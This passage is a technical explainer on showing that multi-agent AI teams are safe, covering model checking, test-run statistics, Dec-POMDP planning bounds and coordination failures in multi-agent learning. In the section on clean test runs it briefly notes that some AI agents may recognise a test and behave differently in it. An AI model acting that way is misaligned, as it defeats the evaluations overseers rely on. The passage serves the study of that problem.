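Suppose the two servers get new, independent needs every round and both agents restart whenever they see a need. At the start of a round, before the needs are known, the probability $x$ of ever having an outage from any working state satisfies $x = 1/4 + (3/4)x$, so $x = 1$ and an outage will eventually happen. Similar equations give the expected total cost.

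Model checkers usually solve these equations approximately. Storm's default precision is 10⁻⁶. When Volk and colleagues loosened it to 0.1, the computed probability of winning the Orchard game fell from 0.63 to 0.58. To show that a team fails less than once in a billion runs, a developer would need a much tighter setting than the default.

If the policy is not fixed, a model checker can compute the highest probability of failure that any policy could cause. The standard calculation assumes a single controller that sees the full state. Such a controller can do anything a team can, so an upper limit on its probability of failure also holds for every joint policy. But the limit may be far too pessimistic. *Verification and Control of Partially Observable Probabilistic Real-Time Systems* (Norman, Parker and Zou, 2015) gives an example in which a controller that sees everything can reach a target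 with certainty, while one that cannot tell two locations apart reaches it with probability at most 1/2.

Norman and colleagues extended PRISM to single controllers with partial observations. Computing the exact best or worst probability is undecidable for these controllers, so their method gives a lower and an upper bound. If the required limit lies between the bounds, the user can refine the calculation and try again, but this may never settle the question.

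### When the probabilities are uncertain

All these calculations take the model's probabilities as given, but developers often estimate them from data. In *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems*, Berthon, Katoen and colleagues (2026) ask whether a group of agents with limited memory can meet a requirement for every set of probabilities within a specified range, whatever the other agents do.

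In one example, two companies share a river and can either treat their wastewater or discharge it untreated. If the water quality is normal and only one company treats its water, the quality becomes high with probability 0.5, so one company can guarantee at least that probability by itself. If every probability in the model may be wrong by up to 0.05, one company can no longer guarantee 0.5, because the true probability may be 0.45. If both companies treat their water, they can still guarantee 0.95.

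Berthon and colleagues prove that the problem is in NP, given a subroutine that answers NP questions instantly, if each probability is off by at most $\varepsilon$ and the group's strategies are deterministic. The same bound holds if the errors depend on a fixed number of unknown quantities. With an unlimited number, their upper bound is much higher. The problem includes finding a strategy for the group as well as checking it. If every agent's controller is fixed and each probability in the resulting chain may vary separately, a known method can compute the worst case in time polynomial in the number of combinations, so state explosion remains. Berthon and colleagues report no implementation, and consider it too early to apply existing techniques for robust planning to multi-agent systems.

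This way of describing errors also conflicts with the strict safety requirement. If every probability may be wrong by $\varepsilon$, a transition that the model gives probability zero may be possible after all. Taking turns would then no longer be strictly safe for the two servers, because the service might fail with probability $\varepsilon$ in each round. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the probability of an outage within 1,000 rounds could be as high as 63%. A modeller who wants a strict guarantee has to justify separately that certain transitions are impossible.

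### What clean test runs can establish

Testing avoids state explosion because a tester only runs the team and sees whether it fails. The tester also doesn't need a model and doesn't need to know how the agents choose their actions.

Suppose the team fails in each run with probability $p$, independently of the other runs. The probability that $n$ runs are all clean is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate,

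$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. After 300 clean runs, the bound is about 1%. A team that failed more often than that would have had less than a 5% chance of passing all 300. The calculation is the same for two agents as for twenty.

Testers need about three million runs without a failure to show that a team fails less than once in a million runs, and no number of runs can show that it meets the strict requirement of never failing. In the tiling problem with a trillion cells, two agents whose board has a single faulty pair of neighbours fail with probability 2⁻⁸⁰. Testers would need about 3.6 × 10²⁴ runs without a failure to show that the failure rate is that low.

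The bound also holds only if the runs are independent. If 1,000 test runs use only 20 randomly chosen starting situations, and the starting situation alone determines whether the team fails, then the test has 20 independent trials and the bound is about 14%, not 0.3%. Runs may also be dependent because the agents keep logs or other memory from one run to the next, or because one faulty simulator produces all the runs.

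Counting rounds instead of runs causes the same problem. If the agents' clocks agree when the two servers start, the agents can take turns for 10,000 rounds without an outage. This shows very little about how likely the clocks are to disagree at the next start, because the run contains only one start. A tester also cannot treat each agent's clean record as separate evidence of safety, because a local policy such as "restart when needed" is safe with some partners and not with others.

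Choosing a team because it passed weakens the evidence too. Suppose a developer generates 100 candidate teams, each of which fails in 1% of runs, and tests each one 300 times. About five will pass every run by luck. A developer who keeps one of these and reports only its 300 clean runs will claim a bound on the failure rate that is too low. Testing the chosen team again with fresh runs fixes this. A correct proof remains valid however many candidates the developer tried first.

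Even independent runs measure the failure rate only under test conditions. For a team, those conditions include how often events in different places happen at the same time. If the two servers need restarts independently in the tests but at the same time during real surges in traffic, the tests will include too few of the dangerous rounds. Message delays and the number of agents may also differ between the test system and the real one, and some AI agents may recognise a test and behave differently in it.

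The result also applies only to the combination of agents that the testers ran. If each of twenty agents can run either an old or a new version of its software, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible teams. Even if the all-old and all-new teams both pass, every mixed team remains untested, and operators who update agents one at a time will run some of them.

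## Near-optimal policies and the risk they leave open

Planners for larger teams usually return a joint policy that is good but not optimal. If the reward penalizes harm heavily enough, a policy whose value is close to the optimum can cause only a limited amount of harm. The argument's fifth premise, that a suboptimal policy inherits no guarantee from the optimal one, is therefore too strong. However, the limit on harm is often too loose to be useful, and many planners can't show how close their policies are to the optimum.

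### Near-optimal, locally optimal and best for its memory

A joint policy $\pi$ is near-optimal if its value is within a stated distance $e$ of the best value any joint policy can reach. *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (Sinha, Geist and Mahajan, 2026) distinguishes global optimality from a weaker property, person-by-person optimality, also called local optimality. A joint policy has this weaker property if no agent can raise the team's value by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs. A planner can also aim for the best joint policy among those that use a given amount of memory.

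A policy can be locally optimal without being near-optimal. In Sinha and colleagues' example, two agents each choose a or b once. The team earns 2 if both choose a, earns 6 if both choose b, and loses 10 if they choose differently. Both choosing a is locally optimal because an agent that switches alone turns a gain of 2 into a loss of 10, but it earns 4 less than the best policy. It would still be locally optimal if the reward for both choosing b were 6,000, so local optimality puts no limit on how far a policy is from the best one.

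Local optimality puts no limit on harm either. Suppose both servers are overheating, and the service will fail unless both agents slow their servers down in the same round. Slowing a server adds 0.1 to the team's loss, and a failure adds $C$. If neither agent acts, the team loses $C$. If only one acts, the team loses $C + 0.1$. Doing nothing is therefore locally optimal however large $C$ is, and the service fails every time, although the agents could have prevented the failure for a total loss of 0.2.

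The best policy for a given memory can also be much worse than the optimum, as in Dec-Tiger when agents remember only their latest observation.

### The hardness of getting close

The tiling proof left open whether planning is easier when a slightly lower value is acceptable. If "slightly lower" means lower by a fixed number of points, planning is no easier, because a modeller can rescale the rewards. On the board with a trillion cells, there are $2^{80}$ pairs of addresses and 1,600 ways to choose the two bits due for checking, so a joint policy that fails in even one run loses at least $2^{-91}$ points on average. Multiplying every reward by $2^{92}$, which takes only 93 binary digits to write, raises that loss to at least 2 points. The best value is then still zero if the board has a solution, and −2 or less if it has none. A planner that could always determine the best value to within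 less than one point would therefore solve the tiling puzzle.

In *The Complexity of Multiagent Systems* (2003), Rabinovich, Goldman and Rosenschein represented a team as a multi-prover interactive protocol, in which a checker with limited time questions several provers who cannot talk to one another. They showed that some complexity bounds stay as high when approximation is allowed. Seuken and Zilberstein (2012), in *Improved Memory-Bounded Dynamic Programming for Decentralized POMDPs*, cite the result as showing that it is NEXP-hard to find an $\varepsilon$-approximation for a Dec-POMDP, meaning a joint policy whose value is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. Aras, Dutech and Charpillet (2018), in *Mixed Integer Linear Programming For Exact Finite-Horizon Planning In Decentralized Pomdps*, report that finding even a locally optimal joint policy is NP-hard.

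For a single agent, Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk use a relative standard in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*. In their definition, an $\varepsilon$-approximation is a polynomial-time algorithm that returns, for every POMDP, a policy $\pi$ with

$$\left|\frac{V^* - V(\pi)}{V^*}\right| \le \varepsilon,$$

where $V(\pi)$ is the policy's value, $V^*$ is the best value for the type of policy allowed, and $\varepsilon$ is at least 0 and less than 1. With $\varepsilon = 0.99$, a policy that earns 1% of the best value is good enough. Even this is out of reach unless widely believed conjectures are false. If the agent reacts only to its latest observation, such an algorithm exists only if P = NP, and the same holds if its rule may also depend on the step number. If the agent may use its whole history, a polynomial-time algorithm cannot even write the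 policy out, so the question becomes whether it can approximate the best value. It can only if P = PSPACE. These limits also apply to teams.

One of the proofs shows how a small shortfall can become a large one. It starts from a logical formula made of $m$ clauses. The process picks one clause at random, and an agent that observes nothing sets the formula's variables one at a time. The agent succeeds if its settings satisfy the chosen clause. If no assignment satisfies every clause, the agent fails with probability at least $1/m$, which is small when there are many clauses. The proof then puts $m^2$ copies of this test in a row and rewards the agent only if it passes them all. For an unsatisfiable formula, the chance of that is at most

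$$\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{m}\right)^{m^2} \le e^{-m}.$$

With 20 clauses, an agent that passes each test with probability 0.95 passes all 400 about once in a billion attempts. If the formula can be satisfied, some policy passes every time. Any algorithm that reliably came within even 99% of the best value would separate the two cases once $m$ was large enough. (The same trick fails for the tiling team, which may fail a single test with probability as low as $2^{-80}$. The chain would need about $2^{80}$ copies.)

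Coming within a fixed number of points is often equivalent to coming within a fixed percentage. If an algorithm always comes within $k$ points, a planner can multiply all rewards by 1,000, run the algorithm and divide the result by 1,000, which leaves an error of at most $k/1000$. Lusena and colleagues show that when rewards are non-negative and have no upper limit, an algorithm that always comes within $k$ points exists exactly when a planner can come within any desired percentage in polynomial time. The equivalence fails for values with a fixed scale, such as the probability of reaching a goal. Lusena and colleagues cite a 1996 result by Burago, de Rougemont and Slissenko that such probabilities can be approximated to within a constant if only a limited number of states can produce each observation.

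The probability of reaching a bad state also has a fixed scale, but approximating it is in general no easier than approximating a reward. In the chain of tests, the best value is a probability that is either 1 or close to 0, so an estimate within 0.4 would show which case holds.

These results, like the theorems about exact planning, concern the worst case. A planner can still try to show that a particular policy is close to the best by proving an upper bound on the reward any joint policy could achieve.

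### Searching from the first step

Exact planners can solve only small problems. Aras and colleagues describe each local policy by the sequences of actions and observations it allows, then use an integer programming solver to choose among these sequences. In Dec-Tiger with four steps, each agent has 777 possible sequences, while there are about $2 \times 10^{14}$ joint policies. The solver finds the best policy in 72 seconds. The only earlier planner that could solve this problem took a few hours.

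Another exact method, multi-agent A-star search, builds a joint policy from the first step onwards. The planner keeps a collection of partial policies, which fix the agents' actions for only some histories. It gives each one an estimate that is never below the value of its best completion, then extends the partial policy with the highest estimate. When a complete policy has the highest estimate, no other policy in the collection can lead to a better one, so it is optimal.

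The planner computes its optimistic estimates by assuming that the agents will receive information they won't have. Extra information can't lower the best achievable value, so the result is a valid upper bound, though it may be loose. In the one-round server example with a penalty of 2.2 for an outage, agents that could see both servers would earn 0.75, while the best joint policy without that information is worth 0.5.

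Koops, Junges and Jansen (2024), in *Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A*, gave up optimality to reach longer horizons. Their policy-finding method limits each agent to its last few observations, usually two or three, and discards partial policies that have made too little progress. In Box Pushing, three observations could form 125 different windows, but only 30 of them can occur. A separate method computes the upper bound by pretending that the agents learn the true state every few steps, instead of at every step. Together the methods give

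$$V(\pi) \;\le\; V^* \;\le\; U,$$

where $U$ is the upper bound. The difference $U - V(\pi)$ limits how much better any joint policy could be, and this holds however the planner found $\pi$.

The table gives the best policy values and upper bounds that Koops and colleagues report, including some values from other planners. In Grid, two robots try to meet, and each has two possible observations. In Mars Rovers, vehicles coordinate their visits to scientific sites, and each has eight possible observations. Box Pushing has 100 states.

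| Problem | Steps | Best policy value | Upper bound | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec-Tiger | 50 | 81.0 | 101.3 | 20.3 |
| Dec-Tiger | 100 | 170.9 | 206.4 | 35.5 |
| Grid | 20 | 14.69 | 17.13 | 2.44 |
| Grid | 50 | 40.49 | 47.21 | 6.72 |
| Box Pushing | 20 | 475.0 | 476.4 | 1.4 |
| Box Pushing | 100 | 2433.5 | 2453.4 | 19.9 |
| Mars Rovers | 50 | 128.9 | 132.8 | 3.9 |
| Mars Rovers | 100 | 249.9 | 265.7 | 15.8 |

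The Box Pushing policy for 100 steps has a value within 1% of the upper bound, and the three most thorough searches for it took 401 seconds in total. This is a strong result because the general problem is NEXP-hard even to approximate. Koops and colleagues report that the earlier search method they built on could compute upper bounds for Box Pushing only up to 10 steps.

Percentage gaps can mislead because they depend on where the reward scale has its zero. The Dec-Tiger policy for 100 steps is 17% below its upper bound. But agents that act at random lose 4,622 points over the same horizon, and the gap is less than 1% of the distance from that score to the upper bound. For safety, the relevant measure is how many harmful events could account for the gap. In Box Pushing, the team loses 5 points whenever an agent bumps into a wall or a box it can't move. A gap of 19.9 points equals the penalty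 for about four bumps, so a policy within 1% of the best could cause about four more collisions per run than an optimal one with the same task reward.

### Planning with statistics of histories

Dibangoye and colleagues took a different approach with FB-HSVI, a planner that both Koops and colleagues and Sinha and colleagues use as a benchmark. Although the agents can't maintain a shared belief while they act, the planner can calculate in advance the probability of each combination of a state and the agents' local histories. This distribution depends only on the model and the rules chosen so far, not on what the agents observe.

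For example, in the two-round server problem the planner starts with four equally likely combinations of needs. Suppose it has the first agent restart its server in round one if needed and the second agent wait. It can then calculate that at the start of round two the first server certainly works and the second needs a restart with probability 1/2. It can also calculate how likely each agent's history is. It can use this distribution to choose the rules for round two, then do the same for any later rounds.

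The team's problem thus becomes one for a single decision-maker, whose state is the whole distribution and whose action is one rule per agent for the next step. The planner keeps upper and lower bounds on the value achievable from the distributions it visits and tries to narrow the gap between them. In the runs that Koops and colleagues cite, the target gap was 0.01. The number of local histories still grows exponentially, so FB-HSVI merges histories and may keep only recent observations. It reaches a value of 170.9 on Dec-Tiger with 100 steps, but has no reported result for Box Pushing at that length.

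Koops and colleagues found policies whose values exceed some of FB-HSVI's published upper bounds, so those bounds were wrong. Such errors are hard to notice because an upper bound applies to every joint policy, and checking it may require repeating the whole calculation or finding a policy that exceeds it. By contrast, anyone with the model can recompute the value of a given policy, and Koops and colleagues rechecked theirs with separate software.

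### Building from the last step and improving one agent at a time

Memory-bounded dynamic programming starts from the last step and works backwards. At each stage it combines the policy trees for the remaining steps into trees that are one step longer. To limit their number, it keeps only a few per agent, choosing ones that do well in situations the team is likely to reach. This makes very long horizons possible. Seuken and Zilberstein report solving the Broadcast Channel problem for 100,000 steps within a day.

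The original version struggled when agents had more than a few possible observations. With two actions, five observations and five trees kept per agent, it would have to compare about 39 million pairs of trees at every stage. Seuken and Zilberstein's improved version plans carefully for only the few most likely observations and fills in the other branches by a quick local search. They prove that this shortcut costs at most

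$$T^2\,(1-c)\,(R_{\max}-R_{\min}),$$

where $T$ is the number of steps, $R_{\max}$ and $R_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest rewards possible in one step, and $c$ is the probability that the observations planned for carefully include what the agents actually see, in the least favourable case.

This bound is rarely informative. With 100 steps and $c = 0.99$, it equals $100\,(R_{\max}-R_{\min})$, the largest possible difference in value between any two policies. It also covers only one of the method's shortcuts. Seuken and Zilberstein could not bound the loss from discarding trees, because how good a tree is for one agent depends on the other agents' policies for earlier steps, which the planner has not yet chosen. They acknowledge that the bound is mainly of theoretical interest. Their policy for Box Pushing with 100 steps had a value of 2112, a figure they called preliminary. Koops and colleagues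 later computed an upper bound showing that this value was at most 14% below the best possible.

The shortcuts that make these planners fast also affect where their policies are likely to be weak. An observation that signals danger may be rare, and improved memory-bounded dynamic programming plans least carefully for rare observations. An agent that remembers only its last three observations no longer has a warning from four steps ago. Koops and colleagues raised the value of their policy for Mars Rovers with 100 steps from 234.1 to 244.0 by merging some unlikely histories, so an agent has to act the same way after each of them. Such changes can raise the average reward while making rare situations more dangerous, and this danger cannot be seen from the value alone.

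Sinha and colleagues' 2026 method gives each agent a fixed number of memory states and improves the agents' rules in turn, starting from random ones. It works backwards from the last step. At each step, it finds the action and next memory state that would be best for an agent if everything else stayed the same, then moves the agent's rule only part of the way towards that choice.

On its own, this kind of improvement easily gets stuck. In the example with choices a and b, suppose each agent starts by choosing a with probability 0.9. The first agent then expects 0.8 from a and −8.4 from b, so it settles on a, and the second agent does the same. To avoid this, Sinha and colleagues replace the expected reward at first by

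$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda X}\big],$$

where $X$ is the reward and $\lambda$ is a positive number. This formula gives extra weight to high rewards. With $\lambda = 1$, choice a scores about 1.9 and choice b about 3.7, so the first agent switches to b and the second follows. The method gradually lowers $\lambda$ to zero, so the last rounds of improvement use the ordinary expected reward. Until then, it gives little weight to losses. Choice b wins at first even though it carries a 90% chance of losing 10 points.

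The method provably converges, but to a weak optimum, in which no agent can gain by changing its rule at a single step. This is weaker than person-by-person optimality, because an agent may be able to gain only by changing both what it stores at one step and how it uses that memory at a later step. In Sinha and colleagues' tests on Dec-Tiger with 100 steps, versions without the partial updates scored −200, which is what two agents earn by listening at every step and never opening a door.

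The full method does much better, and its results show how much memory matters in different problems:

| Problem, 100 steps | One memory state | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec-Tiger | −123.0 | 120.3 | 145.1 | 152.0 |
| Box Pushing | 2228.6 | 2352.2 | 2410.7 | 2421.3 |
| Mars Rovers | 252.6 | 252.0 | 253.9 | not tested |

With one memory state, an agent can react only to its latest observation and the step number. Such agents do very badly in Dec-Tiger but reach 91% of the upper bound in Box Pushing. Sinha and colleagues conclude that the larger benchmarks are easier than their size suggests, and call for harder ones that require memory. The Mars Rovers result with three memory states also beats the best value in Koops and colleagues' comparison and narrows the gap to the upper bound from 15.8 to 11.8.

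These are the best policies that the method found, but better ones may exist for each memory size. For Mars Rovers, two memory states gave a slightly lower value than one, even though an agent with two can ignore one of them. On Dec-Tiger with 20 steps, three memory states gave 31.6, which exceeds the values from both FB-HSVI and Koops and colleagues' planner. No one could tell from those two planners' values alone that a better policy existed.

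### From a value gap to a probability of harm

Suppose the reward consists of a task reward minus a penalty $C$ if the team reaches a bad state during the run. Let $p$ be the probability that a joint policy $\pi$ does so. Let $R$ be the most task reward that any joint policy can earn on average when nobody counts the penalty, and let $V$ be the best value when the penalty counts. The policy earns at most $R$ from the task and loses $Cp$ on average, so its value is at most $R - Cp$. If it is within $e$ of the optimum, its value is also at least $V - e$. Therefore

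$$p \;\le\; \frac{R - V + e}{C}.$$

In the one-round server example, the agents can earn $R = 1$ by each restarting when needed. With $C = 2.2$, the best joint policy has one agent restart when needed while the other always waits, which gives $V = 0.5$ and no outages. If both agents restart when needed, the value is $1 - 2.2/4 = 0.45$, which is within $e = 0.05$ of the optimum. The bound is then $0.55/2.2 = 0.25$, which exactly matches the actual failure rate of one round in four. A policy within 0.05 of the optimum can therefore cause an outage in a quarter of rounds, even though the optimal policy causes none.

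(This unsafe policy is not locally optimal, because either agent could raise the value to 0.5 by always waiting. A planner that looked for improvements by one agent at a time would have found this one. It would not have found the remedy for the overheating servers.)

The bound is weak when careless behaviour earns a high reward. For the servers, it only limits the failure probability of an exactly optimal policy, where $e = 0$, to $0.5/2.2$, or about 23%, although that policy never fails. In Dec-Tiger, the agents can open the tiger's door several times in a run, so the same reasoning limits the expected number of times instead of a probability. Without counting penalties, two agents that always opened the same door would find the treasure half the time and earn 1,000 points over 100 steps. The smallest penalty for opening the tiger's door is 50, so for the policy worth 170.9, the bound allows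 at least $(1000 - 170.9)/50$, or more than 16, such mistakes per run.

A sharper bound is available if the designer knows a smaller penalty $C_0$ that already makes some policy without violations optimal. At that penalty, a joint policy with task reward $T$ and violation probability $p$ cannot beat the safe one, so $T - C_0 p \le V$. At the actual penalty, a policy within $e$ of the optimum satisfies $T - Cp \ge V - e$. Subtracting one from the other gives

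$$p \;\le\; \frac{e}{C - C_0}.$$

For the servers, $C_0$ is 2 and the bound is again $0.05/0.2 = 0.25$, but now it shrinks to zero as the policy approaches the optimum. A joint policy within 0.01 of the optimum causes outages in at most 5% of rounds.

This bound can also show that a policy meets the strict safety requirement. A deterministic joint policy for the servers either never causes an outage or causes one with probability at least 1/4. With $C = 2.2$, any deterministic joint policy whose value is less than 0.05 below the optimum therefore never causes an outage. So the fifth premise is false as a general statement. To use this result, however, the designer must know $C_0$ and the smallest violation probability that an unsafe policy can have. If that probability could be as low as $2^{-80}$, the permitted value gap would be far too small for any practical planner to achieve.

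If the reward includes no penalty for harm, as in the original server example, near-optimality gives no protection at all.

A developer who has both the model and the policy can compute $p$ directly with a model checker, as long as the number of combinations of states and memory nodes is manageable. If the policy's own value is known, the first bound can be computed without the optimum, because $V(\pi)$ can replace $V - e$. The bounds are most useful when a policy is too large to check but its planner guarantees a value or a maximum distance from the optimum.

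### Raising the penalty

A designer can tighten both bounds by raising the penalty $C$. For the servers, with $e = 0.05$, the first bound falls from 25% at $C = 2.2$ to 5.5% at $C = 10$, 0.55% at $C = 100$, and one in a million at $C = 550{,}000$. The optimal policy is the same for every penalty above 2, so raising the penalty further doesn't reduce the reward an optimal team earns.

The difficulty is keeping $e$ fixed. Seuken and Zilberstein's error bound grows in proportion to the range of possible rewards, and so does the penalty's contribution to that range. If a planner's error is 1% of $C$, the first bound becomes

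$$p \;\le\; \frac{R-V}{C} + 0.01,$$

which never falls to 1%, however high the designer sets the penalty. Numerical accuracy causes the same trouble. With a penalty of 550,000, a calculation that is off by one part in a million of the penalty is off by 0.55, which is more than the best safe policy earns. Holding the error at a fixed number of points while the penalty grows means demanding ever higher relative accuracy, which the hardness results show cannot be counted on.

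High penalties also make it easier for a search to get stuck. In the example with choices *a* and *b*, the first agent responds to the second agent's starting rule. If there is no penalty for choosing differently, the pair reaches the better outcome whenever the second agent starts by choosing *a* less than 75% of the time. With a penalty of 10 the limit falls to 57%, and with a penalty of 1,000 it is just over 50%. A team that starts between these limits settles for the worse outcome only because the penalty went up. In an extreme case, a high fixed penalty for casualties led Shmueli and Shperberg's agents to avoid combat altogether.

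Some risk may be unavoidable. Suppose the service fails in one run out of 1,000 even if both agents always wait, and no joint policy does better. Every joint policy then loses at least $C/1000$ on average, so $V$ falls as the penalty $C$ rises, and the bound can never drop below 1 in 1,000. Beyond some point, a higher penalty only makes the team give up more of its task for ever smaller reductions in risk.

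## Teams that learn their policies

Planners start from a complete model of the team and its surroundings. Many teams have no such model, or have one that is too large to plan with, so developers let the agents learn by trial and error. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, the agents act in a simulator or in the real world, and a training program adjusts their policies to increase the shared reward. The fifth premise also covers these learned policies. Some training methods come with proofs, including proofs about safety, but these mostly apply to idealised versions of the methods used in practice.

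### Central training and local choices

Most methods train the agents centrally and then let them act separately. According to *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization* (2020), the training program may use every agent's history, the shared rewards, and all the policies and value estimates.

Many of these methods estimate a joint action value $Q_{\text{tot}}(\tau, a)$, the total reward to expect if the team takes joint action $a$ after joint history $\tau$. The agents cannot use this estimate directly, because none of them knows $\tau$. Even a central computer would struggle to find the best $a$, since the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Value factorisation deals with both problems by giving each agent its own function $Q_i(\tau_i, a_i)$ of its own history and action. *QTRAN* (2019) states the condition that these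 functions should meet:

$$\arg\max_{a} Q_{\text{tot}}(\tau,a) = \Big(\arg\max_{a_1} Q_1(\tau_1,a_1),\;\dots,\;\arg\max_{a_n} Q_n(\tau_n,a_n)\Big).$$

Under the individual-global-max (IGM) condition, if every agent picks the action that scores highest under its own function, the result is the best joint action. *Revisiting Action Factorization for Complex Action Spaces* (2026) notes that the computation needed to find the best joint action becomes polynomial under this condition.

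The method VDN satisfies IGM in the simplest way, by defining $Q_{\text{tot}}$ as the sum of the agents' functions. QMIX allows any combination that never falls when one agent's value rises. Both guarantee IGM, but *Centralizing State-Values in Dueling Networks for Multi-Robot Reinforcement Learning Mapless Navigation* (2021) points out that they restrict which joint values a team can represent. A later method, QPLEX, can represent every joint value function that satisfies IGM.

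For some teams, however, no local functions satisfy IGM. Suppose the team loses 3 points for an outage in the one-round server example. If only one server needs a restart, the best joint action is for its agent to restart it and the other agent to wait. Each agent's function must therefore rank restarting highest whenever that agent sees "needed". When both servers need a restart, both agents restart and the team earns 2 − 3 = −1, although a single restart would have earned 1. A training program that sees both servers can learn all the joint values correctly, but no pair of local functions always selects the best joint action. *Rethinking Individual Global Max in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes such losses as unavoidable when agents have limited perception, and warns that the errors accumulate during training.

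### The climbing game

Q-learning, a standard method, provably finds the true value of every action for a single agent in a fixed environment if the agent keeps trying all its actions and shrinks its learning rate slowly enough. In a team, each agent's partners are learning too, so the value of an action keeps changing and the proof no longer applies.

Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, studied this in very simple games, where two agents repeatedly choose one action each and receive a common reward. After each round, an agent that took action $a$ and received reward $r$ updates its estimate by

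$$Q(a) \leftarrow Q(a) + \lambda\,(r - Q(a)),$$

where $\lambda$ is the learning rate. The agents explore at first and increasingly choose the actions with the highest estimates. Claus and Boutilier found that such learners converge to an equilibrium, which in a game with a shared reward is a locally optimal joint action. It need not be the best one, as their climbing game shows:

| | Agent A: a0 | a1 | a2 |
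|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent B: b0** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **b1** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **b2** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best joint action is a0 with b0, which earns 11. But while both agents choose at random, a0 earns A an average of (11 − 30 + 0)/3, or about −6.3. A's other actions average −7.7 and 3.7, so A comes to prefer a2. B's actions average −6.3, −5.7 and 1.7, so B comes to prefer b2, and the pair earns 5. With more exploration, B finds that b1 earns 6 against a2 and switches. A then finds that a1 earns 7 against b1 and switches. The agents stay at a1 with b1, because if either one alone tries its part of the best joint action, the pair gets −30. If B chooses only between b0 and b1, a0 is A's best action only when B chooses b0 more than 77% of the time.

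Letting the agents see each other's actions helps only a little. An agent can then learn that a0 with b0 earns 11, but it still judges each action by how often its partner has chosen b0.

Larger penalties make the problem worse. In another of Claus and Boutilier's games, two joint actions earn 10 and a mediocre one earns 2, but the agents incur a penalty if each plays its part of a different 10-point action. Against a partner that chooses at random, the mediocre action has the highest average payoff whenever the penalty exceeds 8. With a penalty of 100, the agents are almost certain to settle on the mediocre action.

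Value factorisation can fail in the same way. If all nine joint actions of the climbing game are equally common in the training data, the best additive fit assigns −9.2 to the joint action worth 11 and 8.8 to the one worth 5. The agents then choose a2 and b2. (The fault here lies with additivity. Two functions that rank a0 and b0 highest would satisfy IGM.)

In the original game, the learners end up avoiding the penalties. But suppose every joint action except a0 with b0 also causes a failure that subtracts 20 points. Actions a2 and b2 still have the best averages, and the agents still move from there to a1 and b1. They now fail in every round, even though a0 with b0 would avoid the failure.

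Claus and Boutilier suggest that agents explore optimistically by giving extra weight to an action's best outcomes, much as Sinha and colleagues' planner does at first. This makes the best joint action easier to find, but the agents incur more penalties while they search, which may be acceptable in a simulator but not on working servers.

### Conventions and unfamiliar partners

A team that has learned an excellent joint policy may still depend on arbitrary conventions. Suppose a developer trains two teams to run the two servers, and both learn to take turns. The first agent acts in odd rounds in one team and in even rounds in the other. If an operator pairs the first agent of one team with the second agent of the other, both agents act in the same rounds, and the service fails the first time both servers need a restart in one of those rounds.

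Researchers call an agent's score with its training partners self-play, and its score with separately trained partners cross-play. The usual test is the cooperative card game Hanabi. Players build five stacks of cards, one for each colour, and can score up to 25 points. They see everyone's cards except their own and share a limited supply of hints about colours and numbers. The game ends if they misplay three cards.

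*The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) paired ten separately trained agents with each other, all of which had scored about 20 or more in two-player self-play. Scores dropped sharply, and some agents scored almost nothing with any new partner. One agent used colour hints to tell its partner to discard the fourth card, while another used them to indicate which card to play. Games with SmartBot, a hand-written program, always crashed because the learned agents made moves that SmartBot's rules assume nobody will make.

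A year later, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained twelve agents with one of the strongest methods of the time, using four network designs. These agents averaged 23.97 in self-play and 2.52 in cross-play.

Hu and colleagues explain the problem using a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers. If both choose the same lever, they score 1 point for any of the first nine and 0.9 for the tenth. Self-play teaches a pair to agree on one of the nine, but a separately trained partner will choose the same one only about 11% of the time. The 0.9 lever is the better choice with a stranger because it is the only one both players can distinguish from the others.

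Their method, Other-Play, trains each agent with partners that label equivalent things differently. It looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\big[J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))\big],$$

where $J$ is the expected reward and $\phi$ is a random relabelling that leaves the game unchanged, such as swapping the colours in Hanabi. A convention like "blue means play your first card" stops working under relabelling, so the agents don't learn it. Other-Play raised the cross-play average from 2.52 to 15.32. It reached 22.07 when the agents also learned to predict which cards were playable.

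Hu and colleagues also asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with an ordinary self-play agent. The players averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. Even with the Other-Play agent, teams lost all their lives in 45% of games, compared with 85% with the self-play agent. Adding a third player also caused problems for Other-Play. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that Other-Play agents in three-player games averaged 23.98 in self-play but 17.36 in cross-play.

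### Cross-play in 2025 and 2026

By 2025, a much simpler method had almost closed the gap in Hanabi. Training often includes a small entropy bonus, which rewards an agent for keeping its choices random. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) raised this bonus well above its usual level in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*. After training, they removed the randomness by having each agent always take its most likely action. The table compares entropy weights of 0.01 and 0.05 (0.08 for five players), using four training runs for games with up to four players and five runs for five-player games.

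| Players | Low entropy, self-play | Low entropy, cross-play | High entropy, self-play | High entropy, cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

The low-entropy results show that five agents can score 24.09 together but only 0.32 with agents from other runs of the same program. Testing a team only as a unit would not reveal this problem.

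Forkel and colleagues also prove that, in any Dec-POMDP, a high enough entropy weight leads training to the same joint policy from every starting point. The proof assumes that the program stores a separate probability for every action after every local history and follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps. An earlier version of the paper extended the result to ordinary steps with noisy estimates, but they withdrew the extension after finding a mistake in its proof. Training neural networks on sampled games departs even further from these assumptions.

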